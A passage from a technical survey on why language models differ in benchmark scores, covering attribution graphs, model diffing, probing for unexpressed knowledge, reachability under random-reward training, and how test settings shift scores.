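Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s, d_s is its decoder vector, and e_t is the encoder vector of the target feature t. The matrix J describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry the source's output to the target. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the target's other incoming edges are 1.5 and −0.5, its total input is 3.

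Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They add up each node's influence on the output along all paths and keep the most influential nodes and edges. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues remove about 90% of the nodes and cut the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then group features with similar roles, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, into supernodes. The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in that model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

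### What the graph leaves out

The errors that researchers add back appear in the graph as error nodes. These influence other nodes but have no inputs, so the graph cannot show what caused them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had caused the refusal. Because transcoders are imperfect, a feature missing from the weaker model's graph could mean that the model lacks the concept or that its transcoder failed to learn it.

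Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits why attention heads attended to particular tokens, though it includes the information they moved between tokens. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, for the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Further work found three features that seem to mark correct options and affect the choice, but how they work is still partly a guess. This gap in the graphs seriously limits their use for explaining score differences, because many benchmarks are multiple-choice.

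Graphs also include only active features, so if a model fails because a feature it needed was suppressed, the graph won't show that feature. Ameisen and colleagues look for suppressed features by comparing pairs of similar prompts that produce different behaviour.

### A two-hop question in two models

The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. In a model that answers correctly, the graph typically leads from Dallas features to Texas features and on to features that promote "Austin". A second path leads from "capital" to features that promote the names of capitals. Suppose a weaker model answers "Houston". Its graph could suggest several explanations, each with its own test:

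| Possible cause | Weaker model's graph | Test in the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| It does not connect Dallas with Texas | No Texas features | Activate Texas features. The answer should become "Austin". |
| It does not know the capital of Texas | Texas features, but no Austin features | Ask for the capital of Texas directly. It should fail again, and stronger Texas features should not help. |
| It knows both facts but does not link them | Texas features with weak or no edges to Austin features | Ask about each fact separately. It should get both right, and strengthening the Texas features should produce "Austin". |
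| It finds the answer but does not output it | Austin features, with stronger features for Houston | Suppress the Houston features. The answer should become "Austin". |

The separate questions are needed to distinguish the first and third cases, because activating Texas features could help in both. If strengthening those features has no effect even though the model answers both separate questions correctly, the features may appear too late in the network for the layers that look up capitals to use them. Activating them in an earlier layer would test that. Strengthening the Austin features would be a poor test of any explanation because it supplies the answer.

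Experiments on Google's Gemma-2-2B support parts of this scheme. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built graphs for 100 questions of this kind, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. A language model that grouped the features found the intermediate step in 97 graphs, and the researchers found it by hand in two more. Doubling the activations of the features for this step made the correct answer more probable, and setting them to zero made it less probable, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. A missing intermediate step can therefore explain at most one of the model's failures. More often, the step was present but too weak, or something went wrong after it.

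Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, intervened separately on the features for the city, the state and the capital. They suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With the best combination of features and intervention strength chosen for each pair, this worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Intervening on random features from the same layers worked for 0.7% of pairs, and intervening on features chosen only for their influence in the graph worked for 4.2%. Nevada, Maine and a few other states rarely worked as targets, probably because the model already gave their capitals a low probability. The same method worked for only 18.9% of pairs when the question asked for a painter's first name, so state capitals may be an unusually easy case.

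### From one prompt to a benchmark gap

An attribution graph explains one token of one answer. In the earlier example of a 4-point gap, the two models disagreed on 60 questions, so a full comparison would need at least 120 graphs. Patel and colleagues say that fully annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours, so 120 graphs would take 120 to 240 hours. This assumes one-token answers, but a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens on a competition problem, and an error could start at any of them.

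Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) reduce this work in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* by tracing only a few tokens per sentence. They choose tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. They aimed to detect written reasoning that does not reflect the model's computation, but the same selection could help locate where a weaker model's solution fails.

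Matching the features of two models is also difficult. Each model has its own transcoder, and nothing pairs the features of one with those of the other. Even within one model, different features can do the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The type of transcoder also affects the graph. For the same model and the same prompt about capitals, the average path through the graph had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. A difference between two models' graphs may therefore come from the transcoders.

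Grouping features into supernodes makes two graphs easier to match, because a researcher can look for a "Texas" group in both without pairing individual features. But the groups depend on judgement, and people make mistakes even on simple tasks. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found such errors only because they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. An exhaustive check like this is impossible for most benchmark questions.

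### Automatic annotation

Several projects in 2026 automated the grouping of features. Patel and colleagues give a language model short descriptions of the features in a graph. The model forms groups, assigns the remaining features to them and then revises the result. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one, so annotating the 120 graphs in the example would cost between $6 and $72. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the model's groups scored at least as well as the human ones on automated tests of interpretability. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

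The researchers also annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia. A second language model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers reviewed the top 10 and found two worth reporting. In one, the prompt described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". Features for rivers were active before it wrote "Fork", so they may have reflected what it was about to write. The search shows that annotating graphs in bulk is feasible, but finding the cause of a score gap would require a different criterion, such as which groups consistently differ between right and wrong answers.

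*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups nodes that behave similarly across a set of prompts. To compare nodes, it measures how much each input token contributed to a node's activation and how much the node contributed to each likely next token. It then uses language models to describe the groups and score the descriptions. On the state-capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B, the automatic descriptions predicted the input contributions about as well as human descriptions did (average correlation 0.77 versus 0.78) and predicted the effects on the output better (0.81 versus 0.65). Researchers still have to choose the number of groups.

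ADAG traces neurons, the MLP's own units, and needs no transcoder. This could make models easier to compare, because differences in transcoder quality can't affect the results, and a model and its fine-tuned copy have the same neurons in the same places. However, the graphs may be larger. *ADAG* cites earlier work in which neuron circuits were about as compact as circuits made of SAE features. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, at one typical setting in Gemma-2-2B, neuron circuits had an average of 2,242 neurons, while SAE circuits had an average of 226 features. The larger circuits were no more necessary or specific to their tasks.

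### Circuits across sizes and stages of training

Several studies compare circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task and the connections between them) across models, but none explains a score gap on a standard benchmark.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task and checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit of attention heads and whole MLP layers that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual heads changed roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and was similar in models of different sizes. Larger models used larger circuits.

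Two models may therefore use different heads without any effect on their scores. However, the study provides little evidence about what causes a gap, because the researchers chose tasks that small models can learn, and all but the smallest model performed about equally well by the end of training.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) chose tasks on which model size does matter. They compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". All five models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. When it was "an", only the largest model was right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always chose "a".

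In the largest model, accountant features activated other features that promote "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar features, but far fewer were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. The smallest models seldom had any active. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activations of these features by five on the questions each model had failed, which made "an" much more probable when it was the correct article. Multiplying the activations of random features did not help. The benefit disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, which suggests that the accountant features work mainly through the features that promote "an".

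This experiment comes close to explaining a score gap because it identifies a difference between models, describes what the features do and changes them in the weaker models. On a similar task, the smaller models could work out the number of dogs left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they failed to use a result they had. The experiment did not measure how much of the gap the change closed. It also strengthened features only on failed questions, so it could not show whether the same change would cause new mistakes on other questions. And choosing between "a" and "an" is much simpler than answering a typical benchmark question.

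Results are less encouraging on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removed sentences from the prompts to measure how much each one affected the answers of Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The effects in one model were generally hard to predict from those in another, so an explanation found in a model of one size may not apply to a model of another size.

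### Graphs of what training changed

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid matching features by building graphs of only the difference between two models. They keep the reasoning model's attention weights but replace each of its MLPs with the base model's MLP plus a transcoder:

new MLP output = MLP_base(x) + T(x)

The adapter, T, is trained so that the combined network imitates the reasoning model. Each adapter feature represents part of what reasoning training changed in the MLPs. Because the base MLP already produces most of the output, the adapters need only 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical full transcoder.

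The researchers tested two pairs, Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its R1-distilled version. On reasoning benchmarks, the adapters for the 32B pair nearly matched QwQ-32B's accuracy. Without an adapter, combining the base model's MLPs with the reasoning model's attention did only slightly better than the base model. The category vectors of Venhoff and colleagues had recovered only about 20% of QwQ-32B's advantage, but an adapter can add about a million features across all 64 layers. The adapter's success shows that sparse features can describe the change in the MLPs, but not that the base model already had the ability.

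For the smaller pair, a language model sorted the adapter features into three classes. The researchers added each class to a minimal adapter and removed each from the full adapter. On average across AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond, the minimal adapter scored 46.5% with 1,504 tokens per answer, and the full adapter scored 55.2% with 7,216.

| Class | Features | Accuracy when added | Length when added | Accuracy when removed | Length when removed |
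|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behaviour | 16,200 | +3.1 | +2,729 | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Mathematics, science and code | 64,500 | +1.3 | +283 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | 84,700 | +2.0 | +898 | −2.7 | −2,240 |

The reasoning features changed accuracy the most in both tests, even though they are the smallest class. Hu, Ward and colleagues instead emphasise, correctly, that the subject and language features affect accuracy more relative to their effect on length. The ranking of the classes is uncertain, because a single AIME problem can move the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points.

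The researchers then used attribution graphs to study why the reasoning model so often writes "Wait". In one AIME problem, it had correctly found that the answer was 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". In the graph, this came mainly from adapter features that promote hesitation words, which received input from the words already written and from features that respond to the prompt's formatting. Neither the number 70 nor any adapter feature for checking answers contributed noticeably. The adapter features seem to produce "Wait" without checking the answer, although the base model's own layers might still do some checking. If the researchers froze attention, as is standard, the graph would also omit any check that works by changing where the model attends.

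About 5,600 features, 2.5% of the total, were responsible for this habit. Removing them from the adapter cut "Wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and shortened answers by more than half. Accuracy fell on only one of the four benchmarks, AIME, where it dropped from 26% to 20%, or about two problems. An inserted "Wait" can prevent a mistake, as it did in one of the token-replacement examples, but most of this model's hesitation seems unnecessary on these benchmarks. The graph therefore explains much of the difference in answer length but little of the difference in accuracy.

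## Does a low-scoring model lack the ability or fail to use it?

A benchmark would give zero both to a model that cannot count and to one that counts correctly but writes "there are 1 dog", as Hanna and Ameisen's small models did. This difference matters because a better prompt may be enough to fix the second model, while the first needs more training. Researchers look for unused ability by reading the answer from a model's activations, or by giving the model some training and measuring how far its score rises.

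### How probing works

Probing has four steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights cannot change.
2. Run it on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and save the activation h at one layer and token.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from h.
4. Test the probe on new examples and compare its predictions with the model's own answers.

Most probes are linear and compute p = σ(w·h + b), where σ converts any number to a probability. Training adjusts only w and b. Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

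Barez and colleagues describe a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether activations revealed properties such as a word's syntactic category or a sentence's length. The boom also produced a lasting objection that a probe, because it learns from labelled examples, might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises. In a control task, each word gets a fixed random label, so "dog" might always belong to class 7. Nothing in the model corresponds to these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 92% on random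 labels, its high accuracy is weak evidence that the model encodes parts of speech.

Mathematics makes the problem worse. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so the question's text already contains all the information about it. A probe powerful enough to solve the problem could find the answer without any help from the model. Usable information avoids this by limiting what the reader can do:

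I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here V is a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y) is the lowest average error, in bits, that these predictors can reach on the answer Y without seeing the activations Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest they can reach when they see Z. If a question fully determines its answer, computation cannot add information about the answer, but it can make the answer easier to read. If a linear probe can read an answer from layer 18 but not from layer 2, the layers in between have probably done part of the computation needed to find the answer.

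Information that can be read from a model's activations does not always affect its output. To test whether it does, researchers can remove the information and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Unused information is a nuisance in most probing research, but researchers studying score gaps hope to find it. They then have to show that the model could use it.

A probe may also detect something other than the truth. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), one set of probes predicted whether a mathematics problem was solvable, and another predicted what the model would say about its solvability. Both sets worked, using different directions in the model's activations, but the model's statement was easier to predict than whether the problem was actually solvable.

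### Correct answers that a model never gives

The most detailed study of unexpressed knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question q and a method S of scoring answers,

K = the share of pairs (a, a′) for which S(q, a) > S(q, a′)

where a is a correct answer and a′ is a plausible incorrect one. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

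Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and they added the correct answer if it had not come up. They compared three external scores with an internal score from a linear probe trained on separate questions. The external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

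One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses". The two correct and four incorrect candidates formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The best external score ranked five of these pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

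For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe had a higher K than every external score, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries. Such questions would also count as unsolvable in the pass@k studies of reasoning models.

The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, although the two models' ordinary scores were almost equal, at 22.1% and 22.7%. Models with nearly equal scores can therefore have very different amounts of hidden knowledge. But the comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled answers while the external scores involved no training, so some of the 40% may reflect the benefit of training a scorer.

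The hidden knowledge was also hard to turn into a higher score. When the researchers let the probe choose among each model's 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. Gemma, which had the most hidden knowledge, gained only 1.0 point, while Llama gained 3.3. Average accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was always among the candidates, but then the model didn't have to produce it. Most of the hidden knowledge was an ability to recognise answers that the model could not produce.

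### A wrong threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much of the knowledge that seems hidden inside a model is already visible in its output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them wrong. The model answered "YES" every time, so it scored 50%.

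A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 logical structures and tested it on a thirtieth, repeating this for all 30, so it could not have memorised the structure it was being tested on. They also measured the margin, which is the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". All 1,200 margins were above zero, so the model would always answer "YES" if restricted to these two words. But the margins were usually higher for valid conclusions, and the margin alone had an AUC of 0.887.

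The model was therefore ranking the conclusions fairly well and applying the wrong threshold. Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, a value fitted on other structures, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the margins until they were centred on zero.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
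| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In free responses, the 4B model beats the 0.6B model by 43.2 points. Changing one number in the 0.6B model raises its score by 31.0 points, or 72% of the gap. The 4B model also beats the 8B model by 8.4 points, but 113 of the 8B model's responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". When both models have to choose one of the two words, the 8B model scores higher.

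Comparing the probe with the margin gives three possible diagnoses for a model that answers at chance:

| Probe | Margin | Diagnosis | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The threshold is wrong | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Accurate | At chance | The output does not reflect the information | A change to the model's internals |
| Near chance | Near chance | The probe detects no ability | Neither of these |

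The third diagnosis came from a second task, in which the 0.6B model read a list of moves on a grid and judged whether a given final position was right. It again answered "YES" every time. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little sign that the model had tracked the position. The model scored 50% on both tasks, apparently for opposite reasons.

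The threshold explanation doesn't apply to the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on how the answers to one question are ranked, and moving a threshold doesn't change the ranking. Their 40% corresponds to the difference between the probe and the margin. In the logic task, that difference shrank from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B. Both results could be right, because recalling an obscure fact and checking a short argument are different tasks.

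Some of the probe's success in the logic task came from plausibility rather than logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. For invalid conclusions made by swapping the roles of two things in a sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This larger gap is stronger evidence that the model used the premises.

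### What activations add to simpler predictors

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly might only detect that the question is hard, or that the answer looks incomplete. Villuri and colleagues tested this by having models write conclusions instead of judging them. For the 4B model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, while a probe on the activations reached 0.818.

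Other studies from 2026 also found small benefits from activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness better than features of the prompt by about 3 points at most. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared activations with everything available from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were below 0.005, but the answer was almost fully predictable from the identifiers alone, which left little room for improvement.

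Activations seem more useful before the model has stated an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on responses that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. The interval for this advantage is wide, from 0.129 to 0.365, because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. A language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did better than the probe, so the text contained much of the same information.

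Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported much larger effects in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, used that average as a direction, and picked whichever answer's activations lay furthest along it. This beat choosing the most probable answer by up to 32 points on science questions, but slightly lowered accuracy when the model had to write its own answers to trivia questions. The paper appears to have been retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that they have since reversed their conclusion.

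It is particularly useful to compare a probe trained on model A's activations with one trained on another model's. If the second predicts A's mistakes as well as the first, the probes are detecting something about the questions, not about A. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found this on standard evaluations in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), and they suspect that models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. A probe tested on the whole benchmark may therefore be least informative about the questions on which two models disagree, which are the ones that create the score gap.

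A probe that works on one benchmark may not work on another. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, could detect errors from the activations at the answer's tokens, but their classifier generalised only between tasks that need similar skills. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. They found that some false answers had activations that largely overlapped with those of true answers, so standard detection methods missed them.

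### Reachability

Mao and colleagues measure unexpressed ability by training the model itself. They define reachability as the highest score that a model can be expected to reach from its current state under fixed limits on its training:

Reach_B(θ) = the maximum over allowed procedures A of E[J(A_B(θ))]

Here θ is the starting model, B is the training budget, A_B(θ) is the model after training, J is its benchmark score, and E averages over the randomness of training. The budget also limits the information that training may supply. Any one training procedure gives only a lower bound, because another might do better.

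They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The test had 200 arithmetic word problems made from templates. The model solved seven of them (3.5%) after 462 billion tokens of pretraining and the same number after 839 billion. The researchers then gave both checkpoints 500 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, in four runs each.

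The earlier checkpoint reached 8.5% in its best run and the later one 55%. Their averages over four runs were 5.3% and 31.1%, so the best run exaggerates what the later checkpoint usually achieved. The difference still looks real, because the later checkpoint's worst run (16.5%) beat the earlier one's best. If the two were equally trainable, all four runs of one would beat all four runs of the other by chance only about 3% of the time. Reachability didn't rise steadily, however, since a checkpoint at 1,469 billion tokens reached only 19.5% in its best run.

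This experiment can't show whether training revealed an ability or built one, since the rewards gave the model information about which answers were right. The training was evidently too short to teach arithmetic from nothing, because a checkpoint at 34 billion tokens gained only 0.4 points on average, but the training might have completed a half-learned skill.

### Training with random rewards

Mao and colleagues assigned rewards by coin flip to remove the information about correct answers. The model writes four responses to a problem, each gets a reward of 0 or 1, and training favours the rewarded ones. The rewards do not depend on the answer key, so changing the key would not change the training. Other researchers had already found that random rewards can improve Qwen models on mathematics benchmarks.

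With random rewards, the two checkpoints that scored 3.5% reached no more than 4.5%. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added 4.3. The first large gains from random rewards came in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data, including school mathematics problems. At the first checkpoint of that stage, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four ended at 17.5% or less. At most later checkpoints the average gain was small or negative, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve.

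The mid-training model may write better responses, so rewards assigned by coin flip more often go to good ones. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from the start of mid-training, on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Responses written by | Model trained | Score before | Mean after | Best after | Before and mean after, with another extraction rule |
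|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the quality of the responses can't be the whole explanation. The statistical support is weak, because only one of six tests planned in advance was significant after correction. That test showed that the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction, when both checkpoints learned from the pretraining checkpoint's responses.

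The last column shows a more serious problem. After answering, the pretraining checkpoint often invented another question, and the usual extraction program could take a number from that extra text. When the researchers cut each response at the start of a new question, the checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, well above the mid-training checkpoint's. Much of its apparent lack of ability was therefore a failure to stop after answering. The two 3.5% checkpoints might also differ under this rule, which would make their equal starting scores misleading.

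### Training on meaningless questions

Training problems can also teach a model something, even when the rewards are random. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced the questions with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, while the other made the whole prompt random. The last mid-training checkpoint scored 20.5% before this training. They trained it 32 times on each version and tested it on real problems.

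The clearest effect of the instruction is that it made scores change more, in both directions. Half of the runs with it moved by more than 10 points, compared with none of the runs without it, whose recorded scores all stayed between 14.5% and 23% during training. Among the runs with the instruction, four gained more than 10 points and eight fell to 5% or less. The best reached 68.5%, but the average was 17.5%, below the starting score.

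The 68.5% run is still evidence of what the model could already do. If the 32 runs had differed only by luck on the 200 test questions, the best would have scored about 26%. The training contained no real problems or correct answers, so the arithmetic skill in that run almost certainly came from earlier training. The best run can show that a skill was available to the model, but the mean shows how rarely this procedure brings it out. A low score after random rewards is very weak evidence that a model lacks the skill, because most runs of a capable model also score low.

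The successful runs may have learned something superficial. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model might simply learn a more reliable way of writing out its answers. In their main experiment, 15 runs with random rewards ended at 50% or higher. When the grader required the answer on a line in the requested form, all 15 fell below 50% and 11 fell to zero, because the models gave the right numbers without following the instructions.

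### What would count as a failure of expression

In the earlier example of a 4-point gap between models A and B, there are 40 questions that only B answers correctly. To conclude that A has the ability to answer them but fails to use it, researchers would first need evidence from A's activations on those questions. Suppose each question has four options, and a probe on A, trained on other questions, picks the right option for 30 of the 40, where guessing would give 10. If a probe on an unrelated model of similar ability also gets 30, or if A's own output probabilities identify the right option just as often, the result does not show hidden knowledge in A.

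The evidence also has to match what the benchmark requires. Recognising the right option is enough for a multiple-choice question, but a model has to produce the answer to an open question. Gekhman and colleagues' probe would therefore explain a gap on multiple-choice questions better than a gap on the open questions they used.

Researchers would then have to make A give the right answers without supplying them. They could change a threshold, add worked examples on other topics, or add a steering vector computed from other questions. The change should correct many of the 40 answers and leave most of A's 350 correct ones intact. Improvement after training with correct rewards would be weaker evidence that A already had the skill, because the training can teach it.

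B needs the same treatment, since it may also have ability it doesn't express. In the logic task, fitting a threshold for both the 0.6B and 4B models reduces the gap from 43.2 points to 11.7. Most of the original gap is therefore due to models failing to express their ability, and the rest may reflect a difference in ability. This result comes closer to meeting the standard than any other in these studies, but it is limited to a synthetic task and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

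The method does not require the models to share an ancestor, because researchers compare each probe with its own model's answers. Fitting a threshold requires only the output probabilities, so it could work on a closed model if the developer provides them.

A failed probe, however, doesn't prove the ability is missing. The information may be in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the model may need to write out intermediate steps before the answer exists anywhere in its activations. When Qwen3-0.6B could reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens, it scored 90.2% on the logic task, compared with 81.0% for the best threshold. On benchmarks that require long solutions, a probe applied before the model starts writing could miss most of the model's ability.

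## How much of a gap comes from answer format and test settings?

Letting Qwen3-0.6B reason in writing raised its score on the logic task by about 40 points. Most test settings have smaller effects, but many of these effects are as large as the score gaps researchers try to explain.

### Settings that change a score

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks, changing one setting at a time.

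| Setting | Largest effect on a model's score |
|---|---|
| Random seed, with everything else fixed | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so some of these effects are partly noise. But the differences between clusters remained after averaging over several runs, and the temperature and top-p results are averages too.

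A model that reaches the token limit before stating an answer gets no credit, so a low limit penalises models that write long solutions. The best prompt also depends on the model. Instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics prompt inside their own chat template, the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Some base models do better without a template, so using the same prompt for a base model and its tuned version can favour either one.

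The harness is the software that sends the prompts, collects the responses and grades them. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through two harnesses with the other settings fixed. The first model scored 26.6% in both, and the second scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. That difference is four answers out of 90, so it could be chance.

The setup can also decide which of two leading models looks better. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. These figures come from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Astra therefore trails Fable by about 9 points when both use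 the standard setup. Comparing Astra's 100% with a Fable score would be fair only if Fable also had a setup adapted to it. Both models are closed, so outsiders can't examine Astra's internals to find out why its two scores differ by 30 points.

### Starting scores that were too low

Training looks more effective than it is if the original model's score is too low. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven widely read papers on RL for reasoning gave for their models before RL. They compared these with scores published by the models' makers or by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers gave much lower scores, and in quite a few cases the model after RL scored below what the original model had achieved in a better evaluation. They suggest several causes, including unsuitable prompts and temperatures, short token limits and poor answer parsing.

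One of the seven papers, which reported gains from random and even incorrect rewards, listed a starting score of about 49% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. A reader of the essay replied that the test setup behind the higher score might also have added 15 points to the trained models' scores, in which case the reported gains would still be right. The essay could not settle this because, as far as its writers knew, the trained models had not been released.

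Other models do allow a check. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several models trained from it. Three of those trained models also appear in the results of Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Model | Xin and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base model) | 50.8% | 64.3% | +13.5 |
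| LIMR (RL) | 74.8% | 76.5% | +1.7 |
| Oat-Zero (RL) | 78.2% | 79.4% | +1.2 |
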